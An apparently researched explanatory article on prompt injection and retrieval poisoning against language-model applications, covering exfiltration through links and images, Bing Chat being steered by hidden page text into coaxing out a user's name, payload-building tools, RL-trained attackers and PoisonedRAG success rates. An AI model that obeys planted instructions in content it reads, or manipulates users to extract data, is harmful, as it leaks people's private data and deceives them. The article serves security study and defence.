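# Security research on applications built on language models: injected instructions, unsafe output, disclosure and repair

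## How applications use language models, and what security researchers test

A language model is a program that continues text, and a language-model application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply. Examples include help-desk assistants, mail agents and coding tools. Since 2022, security researchers have tested these applications by planting text that the model will read and tracing what the application does with the model's output. The attack they study most is prompt injection, in which the model treats text supplied by an attacker as an instruction. The result can be a silly answer, a leaked address or a malicious program running on someone's computer. The outcome depends a good deal on the ordinary software around the model.

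### One request to a shop assistant

In this invented example, an online shop sells kitchen goods and has a chat assistant on its website. The assistant can search an index of customer reviews and use a tool to look up orders. A logged-in customer asks whether a certain kettle is quiet and whether the one she ordered is on its way.

Her browser sends the question to the shop's server, where a program searches the review index for passages close to the question and adds the best few to her message. Searching a document collection and adding the best matches to what the model reads is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The program also adds instructions from the shop's developers, which cover the assistant's tone, the subjects it may discuss and how it can request an order lookup. All the text the model receives for one reply is called the context.

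The model's first reply is a short piece of text in an agreed format, naming the lookup tool and an order number. The model cannot access the database itself, so the shop's program reads that text, runs the query, adds the order record to the context and sends it all to the model again. The second reply is the answer for the customer, a few sentences about kettles and delivery dates. The program passes these to the browser, which turns them into a formatted page, with working links and pictures if the reply contains any.

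| Part of the context | Who wrote it | What an outsider needs in order to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The shop's staff | Access to the shop's code |
| Question and earlier conversation | The customer and the model | The customer's own session |
| Retrieved reviews | Anyone who has posted a review | A reviewer's account |
| Order record | The shop's database, with some free text such as product titles from outside sellers | A seller's account |

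The staff would never confuse a review with their own instructions, but the model gets everything in one input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to the way current agents (applications in which the model chooses and calls tools) generally have to combine trusted developer instructions with outside data. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are only more text, and models sometimes follow instructions in the outside data.

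### What an attack on the assistant consists of

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. For example, someone might use the shop's chat window to try to get the assistant to print the developer's instructions or fetch another customer's order. The shop's lookup tool can block the second attempt by checking that the order belongs to the logged-in account, whatever order number the model requests. Without that check, an instruction telling the assistant to discuss only the customer's own orders would be the database's only protection.

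In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content that the application later reads for someone else. Here the attacker posts a kettle review and never uses the chat window. Weeks later, a customer asks about noise, the search returns the review, and the attacker's text enters her conversation. The lookup runs in her session and concerns her order, so the program correctly returns the record and the ownership check doesn't protect her.

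The planted text is called the payload. In the shop example, it must say enough about kettles and noise for the search to pick the review, and it must contain an instruction for the model. If the aim is to steal data, it must also include a destination for the data.

A sink is a component that acts on the model's output. The shop's two sinks are the database behind the lookup tool and the browser page. In other applications, the sink may be a template engine (a program that fills text into web pages or letters) or a command shell, where an attack can do more harm. A sink can work as intended and still help an attacker. For example, a browser will display any link it receives, including one the attacker chose.

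An exfiltration channel is a route by which private data leaves the application and reaches the attacker. Suppose the assistant's reply includes a link to an outside website, and the link contains the customer's home address. If she clicks it, the website's owner receives the address. A picture whose link contains the address can be worse, because many pages load pictures automatically and she doesn't have to click.

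The attacker gets an address only if the search returns the review, the model follows the instructions in it, the lookup runs, the page renders the link or picture, and the request reaches the attacker's server. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen effect occurred, so it depends on which effect the researcher counts. A researcher who counts every reply in which the model follows the payload will report a higher rate than one who counts only the attempts in which data reached the server.

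### Jailbreaking and poisoned training data

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In jailbreaking, a user gets around the model's own content rules, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions that the model would normally refuse to give. It can happen with no third party in the conversation and no private data at stake.

Vendors treat jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. OpenAI's security bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for flaws reported under stated rules, excludes jailbreaks. Model output earns a reward only if it has a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a second programme that also excludes general jailbreaks. It accepts third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's agent take a harmful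 action or leak sensitive information, provided the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. A single attack can still combine prompt injection with a jailbreak, because an attacker can put a jailbreak inside a payload.

In a brief on agent security, the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, distinguishes poisoning, which sabotages a model during training, from hijacking, which gives an attacker control of an agent in use. Poisoned training data changes the model itself, and every copy of the model carries the change. The kettle review leaves the model unchanged. It has an effect only when a search returns it, and the shop can delete it, though a copy may survive if the assistant saves notes between conversations. Despite its name, "retrieval poisoning" also leaves the model unchanged. An attacker plants documents so that a search returns them and they change the model's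 answer or actions.

### From a translation trick to third-party content

The early demonstrations were all direct injections. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained a competing instruction to return a particular phrase, and GPT-3 returned that phrase instead of a translation. Goodside then added a warning about such tricks to the prompt, but it didn't prevent the injection.

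The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He named it after SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, which lets the visitor write part of the command. Developers were building GPT-3 prompts the same way. A good remedy for databases is to send the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped for something similar for prompts. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

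Within days of the post, Twitter users manipulated a recruitment startup's live bot, which answered any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its own instructions and threaten the president. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, called these effects goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's instructions. They found that simple handwritten inputs could do both to GPT-3, and concluded that a malicious user needs little skill to attack it.

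In all of these cases the attacker was also the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attackers other than the user and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Much of the later research builds on their paper.

The researchers built some of the applications they tested. They gave a chat assistant, running on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, tools for web search, page viewing and email, along with an address book and a small memory. Every tool returned prepared content, and none could reach a real system. In one scenario, the assistant read an incoming email that carried a payload, consulted the address book and sent the payload on to the contacts, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another, the assistant stored part of the payload in its memory. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until a user asked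 it to read the last conversation from memory, and the payload took effect again. They also had an assistant fetch new instructions from a mock attacker's server before each answer.

The other main target was a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. From a sidebar in the Edge browser, it could read the page the user had open. The researchers put payloads in web pages stored on their own computers, inside comments invisible to readers. One payload gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name. When a researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, Bing Chat moved on to friendly questions about work and pen names. After learning his name, it urged him to open a link with a code supposedly made from the name. The payload had not specified any persuasion technique. Other payloads made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results, refuse to use *The New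 York Times* as a source, or promote a fake gift card. Jailbreak text that ended the session when a user typed it was not blocked when it came from a page.

The Bing Chat tests prove that third-party text could change a conversation in a commercial product. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates because they judged success hard to quantify in open-ended chats and left that to later work, though they noted that their payloads often worked at the first attempt. The page was already open in these tests, so they did not show whether a planted page would have turned up in a search. The attacks had weaker results on a third target, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, where the payloads lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. The models and the product date from early 2023, so the results are best read as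 history rather than as a description of any assistant on sale now.

### How authorised testing works

A tester who wants to know whether the kettle review would work on a real shop needs the owner's permission, which comes with conditions. OpenAI's conditions are fairly typical. Under its security programme, researchers OpenAI authorises may test only the listed systems, use only their own accounts, and not access or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data anyway, they must stop, report it immediately and delete every copy. In return, OpenAI promises legal protection. According to SecurityWeek, the newer safety programme keeps these rules and adds several. One addition directly affects tests of indirect injection. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that any account in the role of victim must be a test account belonging to the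 researcher.

Owners can authorise tests only on their own systems. Google warns in its rules that vendors or partners may operate some Google-branded sites, and that it cannot authorise tests on their behalf. Similarly, the invented shop can authorise tests of its chat window and server, but not of the model supplier's machines.

Within those limits, a test of the shop might go as follows. The tester opens one account for the attacker and one for the victim, and places an order from the victim's account with an invented address containing a unique string. The tester then posts the review on a hidden test product, because a review of a real kettle could end up in a real customer's conversation. (Greshake and colleagues kept their pages off the public web for the same reason.) The tester writes the payload to produce a harmless effect that is easy to see. In two of Greshake and colleagues'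 demonstrations, the assistant started talking like a pirate, which proves control as well as any damage would. To test for a leak, the tester checks whether the unique string arrives at a server they control. It also makes sense to repeat the question with the review removed, in case something else caused the odd behaviour.

Researchers need to test a payload more than once, because the same context can produce different replies. If a payload works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5% per attempt, 25 attempts give about a 72% chance. For an indirect injection, this cumulative chance is more realistic than the per-attempt rate, because the review stays in place and every customer question about the kettle is another attempt. A payload can therefore fall well below OpenAI's 50%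 threshold and still affect at least one customer every day on a busy site.

In practice, repeated attacks can succeed less often than the formula predicts. CAISI tried each of five malicious tasks, such as running a hostile script or emailing out a login code, 25 times on an agent built on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had the same independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the average would have reached practically 100%. Some tasks evidently keep failing however often the attacker tries, while others succeed almost at once, so an average can hide the result for the task that matters most.

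### What different kinds of evidence can show

Besides tests like this one, the research includes theory and laboratory experiments. Theorists study whether a model could ever reliably separate instructions from data. Their results can rule out some defences but don't measure how often attacks succeed. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher controls the documents, the model and the payload, and so can study a single step of an attack, such as how often a search returns a planted review. These experiments are less realistic, because a laboratory index may be much smaller or cleaner than a shop's.

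Case reports on deployed assistants describe the attacks most like the theft of the customer's address. A good report traces a payload all the way through a named product on a known date. Case reports can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers seldom write up the products they failed to break. Benchmarks, competitions and tests of live applications do provide rates and allow comparisons between models, but each rate depends on the tasks tested and on the attackers' skill and patience.

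Surveys of the web count the pages and documents that already contain injected instructions. They are the best evidence of what people attempt, but they usually don't show whether any assistant complied. Vendors' advisories and entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities record what people reported and what vendors acknowledged or fixed. These records favour flaws that vendors agree to count, so a payload that works one time in ten may never appear in them.

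## Why planted text can act as an instruction

When the attack in the kettle review succeeds, it is because the model follows an instruction written by a stranger. The usual explanation rests on three premises about how models process text. Together they imply that developers can't guarantee a model will ignore the planted instruction, however carefully they word their own, but they don't imply that the attack will often succeed.

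### The argument from one sequence of tokens

A language model receives its whole context as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The same calculation processes the instructions and any other text in the context, such as reviews, with no separate component for each.

Chat models receive their input divided into roles, such as developer, user and tool output, but the markers that divide the roles are tokens too. A shop's program can put a customer review under the tool label and add a warning that it comes from outside. The label and warning give the model some evidence of the review's origin, but an attacker can try to forge them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that assembles contexts for models, cites an attack called ChatInject, in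 which forged role markers make tool output appear to come from a more privileged source.

The third premise is that training makes obedience to the right source likely but not certain. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared existing applications to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *When Context Gets Root* says ordinary training data has a similar effect, because it consists largely of conversations in which the assistant almost always obeys the developer's instructions. Models now give more weight to instructions from developers and users than to those in tool output. But training only adjusts probabilities, using examples collected in advance, and the model must generalize to reviews written later. The same training would help an attacker if the shop's program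 mistakenly put reviews under the developers' label.

Trained models treat instructions and data differently much of the time, but their design doesn't enforce the distinction. People often shorten this to the claim that models can't tell instructions from data, which is fair only as a description of the design. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the common diagnosis as the lack of any mechanism for telling the two apart, and sets out to train a model on a hierarchy of five levels.

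The argument also holds only if the model has learned to follow instructions in general, a premise that is usually left unstated. A defence called Jatmo removes that premise by taking a model that has not been trained to follow instructions and training it for a single task, such as summarising. An instruction in the data is then more text to summarise. The resulting model can do only that one task, so it would be little use to a shop that wants a conversational assistant.

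### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a database flaw that programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database parses the command without the text, so whatever the visitor typed can only be a value. The programmer doesn't have to recognise hostile input for this to work.

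*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that prompts will probably never have an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries. Its author, a technical director at the centre who signs as David C, explains that a database engine treats commands and stored data differently, so a parameterised query can enforce a boundary that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token. Researchers have tried detecting injections, training models to prefer real instructions and marking the data as data, but in his view all of these try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He also worries that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after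 a decade of leaks.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Developers solved SQL injection by no longer treating user input as a privileged instruction, and the paper argues that models should learn to do the same. David C and the paper disagree about what has to enforce the privilege. A trained model only tends to refuse a forbidden operation, whereas an operating system refuses it every time. David C has the better case if the goal is a guarantee, but a strong enough tendency may be adequate where a rare failure does little harm.

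David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The shop's assistant fits this description because it works in the customer's session and can look up her order, which the reviewer can't do. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. A model has only the text it receives to determine this, so he calls it "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix.

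Much of that reduction can happen outside the model. The shop's program can identify the source of each piece of text because it fetched the text itself. David C recommends putting safeguards in ordinary code, which gives the same result every time. He also quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's.

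To apply the rule, the shop could split the customer's message between two calls to the model. The first would receive the reviews but have no tools. The second would look up the order and receive no reviews. The program would strip links and pictures from the text about kettles, then show both answers on the page. Whatever the review's wording, the planted instruction would reach only a call that was given no address and has no way to send one. This is close to what a parameterised query does, except that the program around the model enforces the boundary instead of the model itself.

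The split protects the address, but the review could still persuade the assistant to praise a noisy kettle. The split is also harder to arrange when one job needs both kinds of text. A mail agent, for instance, may have to read a stranger's message to decide which of its owner's files to send back. Separation outside the model limits what a successful injection can do, but for some applications that limit would remove the feature people wanted. David C says a language model may be the wrong tool in such cases.

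### Defining and counting injections

To measure how often models follow planted text, researchers first had to agree on what counts as a success. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, supplied a definition that later work has largely kept. The user has a target task, made up of an instruction *s* and data *x*. The application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where *f* is the model and ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction *s*′ and data *x*′. An attack *A* is a method of combining these with the original data to make compromised data:

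*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s*′, *x*′)

The attacker can change the data but not the user's instruction or the model. The attack succeeds if the model, given *s* ⊕ *x̃* (the instruction combined with the altered data), performs the injected task instead of the target task. In one example, a hiring manager uses an application to ask a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain tool, and the applicant adds white text on a white background to the résumé telling the model to answer yes.

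The words "instead of" in the definition fit the résumé example better than the kettle review. In the review example, an attacker who wants the customer's address would prefer the assistant to also answer her question properly, so that she notices nothing. Read strictly, the definition excludes such attacks, which are the hardest to spot.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tested five ways of building the compromised data. The first appends the injected task. The second puts special characters such as line breaks before it, the third adds text telling the model to disregard its earlier task, and the fourth adds a fake answer so that the original task looks finished. The fifth combines them all. The researchers used seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection and summarising, as both target and injected tasks, which gave 49 pairings, and sampled 100 combinations of examples for each. They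 ran the combined attack on ten models, from small open ones to GPT-4.

Their main score measures how well the model performs the injected task while under attack. On GPT-4, appending the task with nothing else averaged 0.62. Special characters scored 0.66, text telling the model to ignore the earlier task 0.65, the fake answer 0.70 and the combination 0.75. (In some later tests, simple instructions worked better than complex ones.) These figures are not attack success rates, because a model that summarises badly gets a low score on an injected summarising task even when the attacker controls it completely. The researchers therefore also compared each response with the one the model gave when asked directly to do the injected task. Averaged over the ten models, the combined attack scored 0.62 on performance and 0.78 on this comparison.

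Larger models tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and attack score. The researchers suspect this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from ten models by different developers, but it is consistent with the idea that models are vulnerable because they follow instructions, an ability that Jatmo removes.

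They also tried ten defences. Five change the prompt or the data, and the table gives the results on GPT-4, averaged over the seven target tasks.

| Defence | What the application does | Combined attack's score | Change in normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes the data on unchanged | 0.75 | – |
| Paraphrasing | Has the model reword the data first | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Retokenisation | Breaks rarer words into smaller tokens | 0.41 | −0.06 |
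| Delimiters | Puts quotation marks around the data | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's task after the data | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Instructional | Warns the model about attempts to change the task | 0.38 | −0.02 |

The delimiters directly test the premise about labels. Marking the data lowered the attack's average score considerably, so the marks do carry information. But when the target task was summarising, the attack still scored 0.72, compared with 0.75 without marks. Paraphrasing worked best against the attack, but it reduced GPT-4's normal score on grammar correction from 0.48 to 0.01.

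The other five defences try to detect compromised data. When the researchers asked GPT-4 itself whether a text was safe to process, it caught every combined attack but also rejected 93% of the clean texts in the hate-speech task. The best detector asks the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, this suggests that something in the text overrode that instruction. This detector missed between 0% and 12% of combined attacks, depending on the target task, and raised few false alarms, but it missed 86% of the attacks that used fake answers in the grammar task.

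These findings all concern models from 2023 that produced text and had no tools, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several of the same researchers, tested later defences against attackers who did adapt and found the defences less successful than their developers had reported.

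### What each part of a payload does

A payload for a real application usually has to do four things. It must fit the surrounding text so that the application accepts it and passes it on. It must also state a new task, get the model to do that task instead of or alongside the user's, and produce an effect that the attacker can observe. In the kettle review, the remarks about noise help the payload fit in, and the destination for the data lets the attacker see the result.

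Attackers who neglect the first and last functions can fail even when the model is easy to steer. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the definition, showed this in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* by trying the known techniques on ten commercial applications. The clearest successes were on two chatbots already designed to answer questions. A web design tool also printed a requested phrase, but inside web code, its normal kind of output.

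One of the failures was a decision-making assistant that reworded whatever the user typed and then listed arguments for and against it. The rewording removed the special characters, and the assistant treated the rest of the payload as a decision to analyse. It stalled and returned a server error when given a more complicated payload. Other applications displayed only replies in a fixed format or cut off replies that took too long, so an attacker could control the model and still see nothing on the screen.

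The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that assembles payloads from three components. The framework resembles normal input to the application, the separator marks a break from the preceding text, and the disruptor contains the attacker's task. The disruptor also specifies output in the application's usual form and length, so that the result reaches the screen. HouYi first sends sample questions to the application and uses a language model to infer its purpose. After each attempt, a language model evaluates the reply. HouYi replaces the framework and separator if the attack failed, and otherwise keeps them and tries another task for the attacker.

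They tried HouYi on 36 applications, including the original ten, with five kinds of task and five attempts at each. At least one kind of task succeeded on 31 applications, and ten vendors confirmed the findings. The writing assistant Writesonic confirmed that its hidden instructions had leaked. This confirmation matters because a model asked for its instructions may invent some, and an outsider can't tell the difference. Three of the five applications that resisted used models specialised for a single job, which is consistent with the reasoning behind Jatmo. A fourth reworked the model's output heavily before showing it.

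The 31 out of 36 were applications, not attempts, and in every case the attacker was the user. The harm fell mainly on the application's owner, whose prompt might be exposed or who might have to pay for someone else's computing. Liu, Deng and colleagues estimated that one free product, Parea, could cost its owner $259.20 a day if someone used it constantly at its maximum rate. They deliberately left out payloads planted in outside content, so their results can't be applied to the kettle review. The applications date from 2023, and the researchers expected some of the flaws to disappear as products and models changed.

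### From templates to trained attackers

HouYi revised its payloads by working through strategies that people had written. Later search methods, some borrowed from jailbreaking research, have a language model rewrite the payload after each failure, but they start over for each target and can need many queries. More recently, researchers have trained models to write the payloads. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, RL-Hammer, and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced another.

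Both use reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. The attacker model writes a group of payloads for a given goal, and the defended model processes each one. The reward *r* is 1 if the defended model carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the average reward over many tasks. In PISmith, the attacker has access only to the defended model's outputs, not its internals.

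Each payload's weight in the next training update is (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the payload's reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over its group. If one payload in a group of 16 succeeds, its weight is about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training shifts strongly towards the one that worked. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. Against a defence that stops 99% of early attempts, this would happen in about 85% of groups, since 0.99^16 is roughly 0.85.

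Successful attempts are even scarcer when the target is an agent. Chen, Zhang and Tramer (2026) explain in *Learning to Inject* that a jailbreak needs general compliance, whereas an injection must produce a particular tool call with the right parameters, which random attempts almost never do. Their method adds a reward based on comparisons between candidates. RL-Hammer trains against an undefended model alongside the defended one, so that some attempts succeed from the start. PISmith encourages varied payloads while successes are scarce and gives each success extra weight.

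Attacks can succeed far more often when they don't rely on fixed templates. Yin and colleagues attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection, on 13 sets of text tasks. Two kinds of handwritten template succeeded 4% and 7% of the time on average, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the model nearly safe. The search methods averaged between 11% and 21%. On a single attempt, RL-Hammer succeeded 48% of the time and PISmith 87%. When PISmith could try ten payloads, at least one worked almost every time.

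It is less certain which of the two trained attackers, PISmith or RL-Hammer, is stronger, because PISmith's developers ran that comparison. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained both on a separate set of agent tasks. Against one small model, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks at least once and RL-Hammer 33%, but against another the figures were 27% and 25%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its own attack outperformed both against eight defences, even after both attackers had their full published training, though new attacks tend to do best in the papers that introduce them.

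He and colleagues found that the trained attackers RL-Hammer and PISmith kept rewording a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Developers who retrain a model on thousands of these payloads may therefore be fixing the same weakness repeatedly. An attacker's strategy can vary with the defence it trained against. In examples from *Heads of Security* (2026), RL-Hammer wrote long, repetitive payloads against one defence, while against another it wrote short payloads about permissions already granted, which failed.

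A criminal would have trouble getting the same feedback from a live product. *Learning to Inject* assumes the attacker can detect whether the injected action ran, but the reviewer in the shop would know only when an address arrived. Failed tool calls could also alert the shop if its staff monitor them, as David C advises. Practising on a private copy avoids both problems if the copy resembles the real application. PISmith's attacker trained on 100 examples from one set of questions and then worked on 12 other sets, though always against the same model.

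Developers have no such trouble with their own models, but they need to keep the test realistic. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker trained for indirect injection can edit only untrusted content, such as the text of a single website, a tool's response or a picture of a coffee receipt. An outsider could therefore, in principle, have planted any injection that succeeds.

### Multiplying the chances

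An indirect injection has to get through three stages. The application must put the payload in front of the model, the model must follow it, and the resulting output must have the intended effect. Suppose that a planted review enters the context for half of the relevant customer questions. When it does, the model follows it 20% of the time, and when the model follows it, the effect occurs 90% of the time. These numbers are invented. The overall chance is

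0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09

Out of 100 customers, 50 have the review in their conversation, the model follows it for 10 of those 50, and 9 of those 10 lose their data. Multiplying the chances at each stage (50% × 20% × 90%) gives the overall chance of 9%. This works even if the stages aren't independent, because each chance is calculated only from the cases that got through the stage before.

An attacker who ensured that the search returned the review would double the overall chance of success to 0.18. Ensuring that the model obeyed would raise it to 0.45, while perfecting the last stage would raise it only to 0.10. A defender can work on any stage, and reducing the chance of any one to zero stops the attack. For example, if the shop's page never loads external pictures or shows external links, a payload that depends on them fails even if the model always obeys it.

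Multiplying the three probabilities is risky when they come from different experiments. The search has to return the same text that the model follows, and changes that make one more likely may make the other less likely. A 50% retrieval rate and a 20% rate of following the instruction, for example, may have been measured on different payloads.

Most experiments measure only part of the chain. Studies of planted documents in retrieval systems measure the chance that the model reads the document, and some also examine the model's answer. Liu, Jia and colleagues put the payload directly into the data, so the model was certain to read it, and measured whether the model followed it. Yin and colleagues did the same in their text tasks. Experiments on unsafe handling of output examine the last stage, where a database, browser or shell acts on what the model wrote.

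Tests on agents usually measure following and effect together, because they place the payload in an email or calendar entry that a tool returns. Success rates can vary widely with how much of the effect stage a test includes. Yin and colleagues used the attacker PISmith against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in two such tests. InjecAgent checks a single decision by the agent, and PISmith succeeded there on 95% of single attempts. AgentDojo runs whole jobs, such as managing email or making a bank transfer, and counts a success only if the simulated account or mailbox has changed. The agent must choose the right tool and fill in the right recipient or amount, and PISmith's success rate was 24%. Training PISmith more broadly raised that to 52%, so part of the gap came from its narrower training rather than the extra steps.

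## Experiments on planting text in retrieval systems

The model can follow instructions in the kettle review only if the shop's search retrieves that review from among thousands. Researchers have measured how often searches retrieve planted text, and how that text then affects the model's answer or an agent's actions.

### How a search ranks passages

Before any customer asks a question, the shop's program splits its longer documents into passages. A short review can stay whole. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with related meanings similar vectors. The program stores the vectors in an index.

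When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector as well and compares it with the passages. A common score is the dot product:

*s*(*q*, *p*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*p*)

Here *E* is the embedding model, *q* the question and *p* the passage. The program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. In a made-up example with two-number vectors, (0.6, 0.8) for the question and (0.8, 0.6) for a passage, the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Many applications use cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the vectors so no score can exceed 1. The program then adds the few highest-scoring passages, often five, to the context.

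Suppose the shop's assistant has room for three passages, and the best genuine reviews score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.74 on a question about noise. A planted review that scores 0.77 takes third place and pushes out the one at 0.74, but one that scores 0.72 comes fourth and never reaches the model. The attacker therefore only has to beat the third-best genuine review, but usually doesn't know its score. If another customer later posts a review that scores 0.78, the planted one at 0.77 drops out.

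A planted passage must be retrieved and must then change the model's output. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict. A passage that only repeats a customer's question about kettles will score very well in retrieval but leave the answer unchanged. Text that does change the answer, such as an instruction about a mail tool, may have little to do with kettles and so lower the score.

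### Passages built only to rank

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, concentrated on the retrieval condition. Their attacker has a copy of the embedding model and a set of training questions *Q*, and looks for a passage *a* that maximizes the average score over those questions:

(1/|*Q*|) Σ *E*(*q*) · *E*(*a*)

The attack starts from an ordinary passage and repeatedly swaps single tokens for ones that raise this average. To make several passages, it groups similar questions and builds one passage for each group. The finished passages read as gibberish.

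In one experiment, researchers added planted passages to a collection of more than 2.6 million Wikipedia passages called Natural Questions. They counted the attack as successful if at least one planted passage ranked in the top 20 for a question the attacker hadn't used. Against an embedding model called Contriever, one passage succeeded on 84% of questions and ten on 98%. The attack was much less effective against other models. Fifty passages succeeded on only 19% of questions against one version of DPR, a model trained on pairs of questions and matching passages. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions against every model in that test.

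Passages built for Contriever also worked in other collections, including one on finance, where 50 of them succeeded on 94% of questions. They almost never worked against a different embedding model and had no effect on BM25, a standard keyword search, so an attacker would need to know which model the system uses. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the attack also generously assumes the attacker has a complete set of training questions. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) strengthens the method, reporting success rates about 15% and 17% higher on two collections against ANCE, one of the models that had better resisted the original attack.

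Zhong and colleagues also tried to make the passages carry a message by fixing a false claim at the start of each one and letting the attack change only the rest. Success against Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage, and from 98% to 60% with ten. The drop shows how much harder it is to get a passage retrieved when it must also carry a chosen message. The experiment measured only whether the search returned the claim, not whether a language model repeated it.

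### False answers

PoisonedRAG tests an attack meant to make the search return planted passages and the model give a false answer based on them. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants five passages. In the harder version of the test, the attacker can't see the collection or query the embedding model or the application's language model. GPT-4 writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model given only this passage produces that answer, and asks for another passage if it doesn't. Getting a passage that worked took fewer than three attempts on average. The attacker then puts the question itself in front of the passage so that the search will return it.

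Zou and colleagues compared this with simpler planted texts on 100 questions from Natural Questions. The application passed five passages to PaLM 2, a Google model.

| What the attacker planted | Planted passages that the search returned | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Gibberish built only to rank | 99% | 1% |
| Gibberish built only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
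| An instruction that contains the question | 73% | 62% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

How much the conditions conflict depends on the collection. In HotpotQA, another set of questions about Wikipedia, the search returned 99% of the false passages even when they didn't begin with the question, and the attacker's answer appeared every time.

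A large collection gave little protection. With all 21 million pieces of Wikipedia in the index, PoisonedRAG succeeded on between 94% and 100% of questions, depending on where the questions came from. For 1,000 questions the attacker hadn't targeted, the search returned a planted passage only 0.3% of the time and none of the answers changed, so spot checks on unrelated questions would have missed the attack.

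These rates depend heavily on the setup: the researchers planted five passages and the application retrieved only five, so the model often had no genuine passage to compare with the false ones. When the application retrieved 50 passages, success on HotpotQA dropped from 99% to 41%. With five planted passages, Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, had given the false answer on Natural Questions 97% of the time. Other researchers later planted only one and reported 58%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks.

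The attack's success also depends on the language model. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on newer models. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 gave a planted false answer 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 48% and GPT-5-mini 6%. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided the false answer by declining to answer, which it did 93% of the time. Declining is safer than giving a false answer, but an assistant that declined this often would be useless.

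### The retrieval barrier

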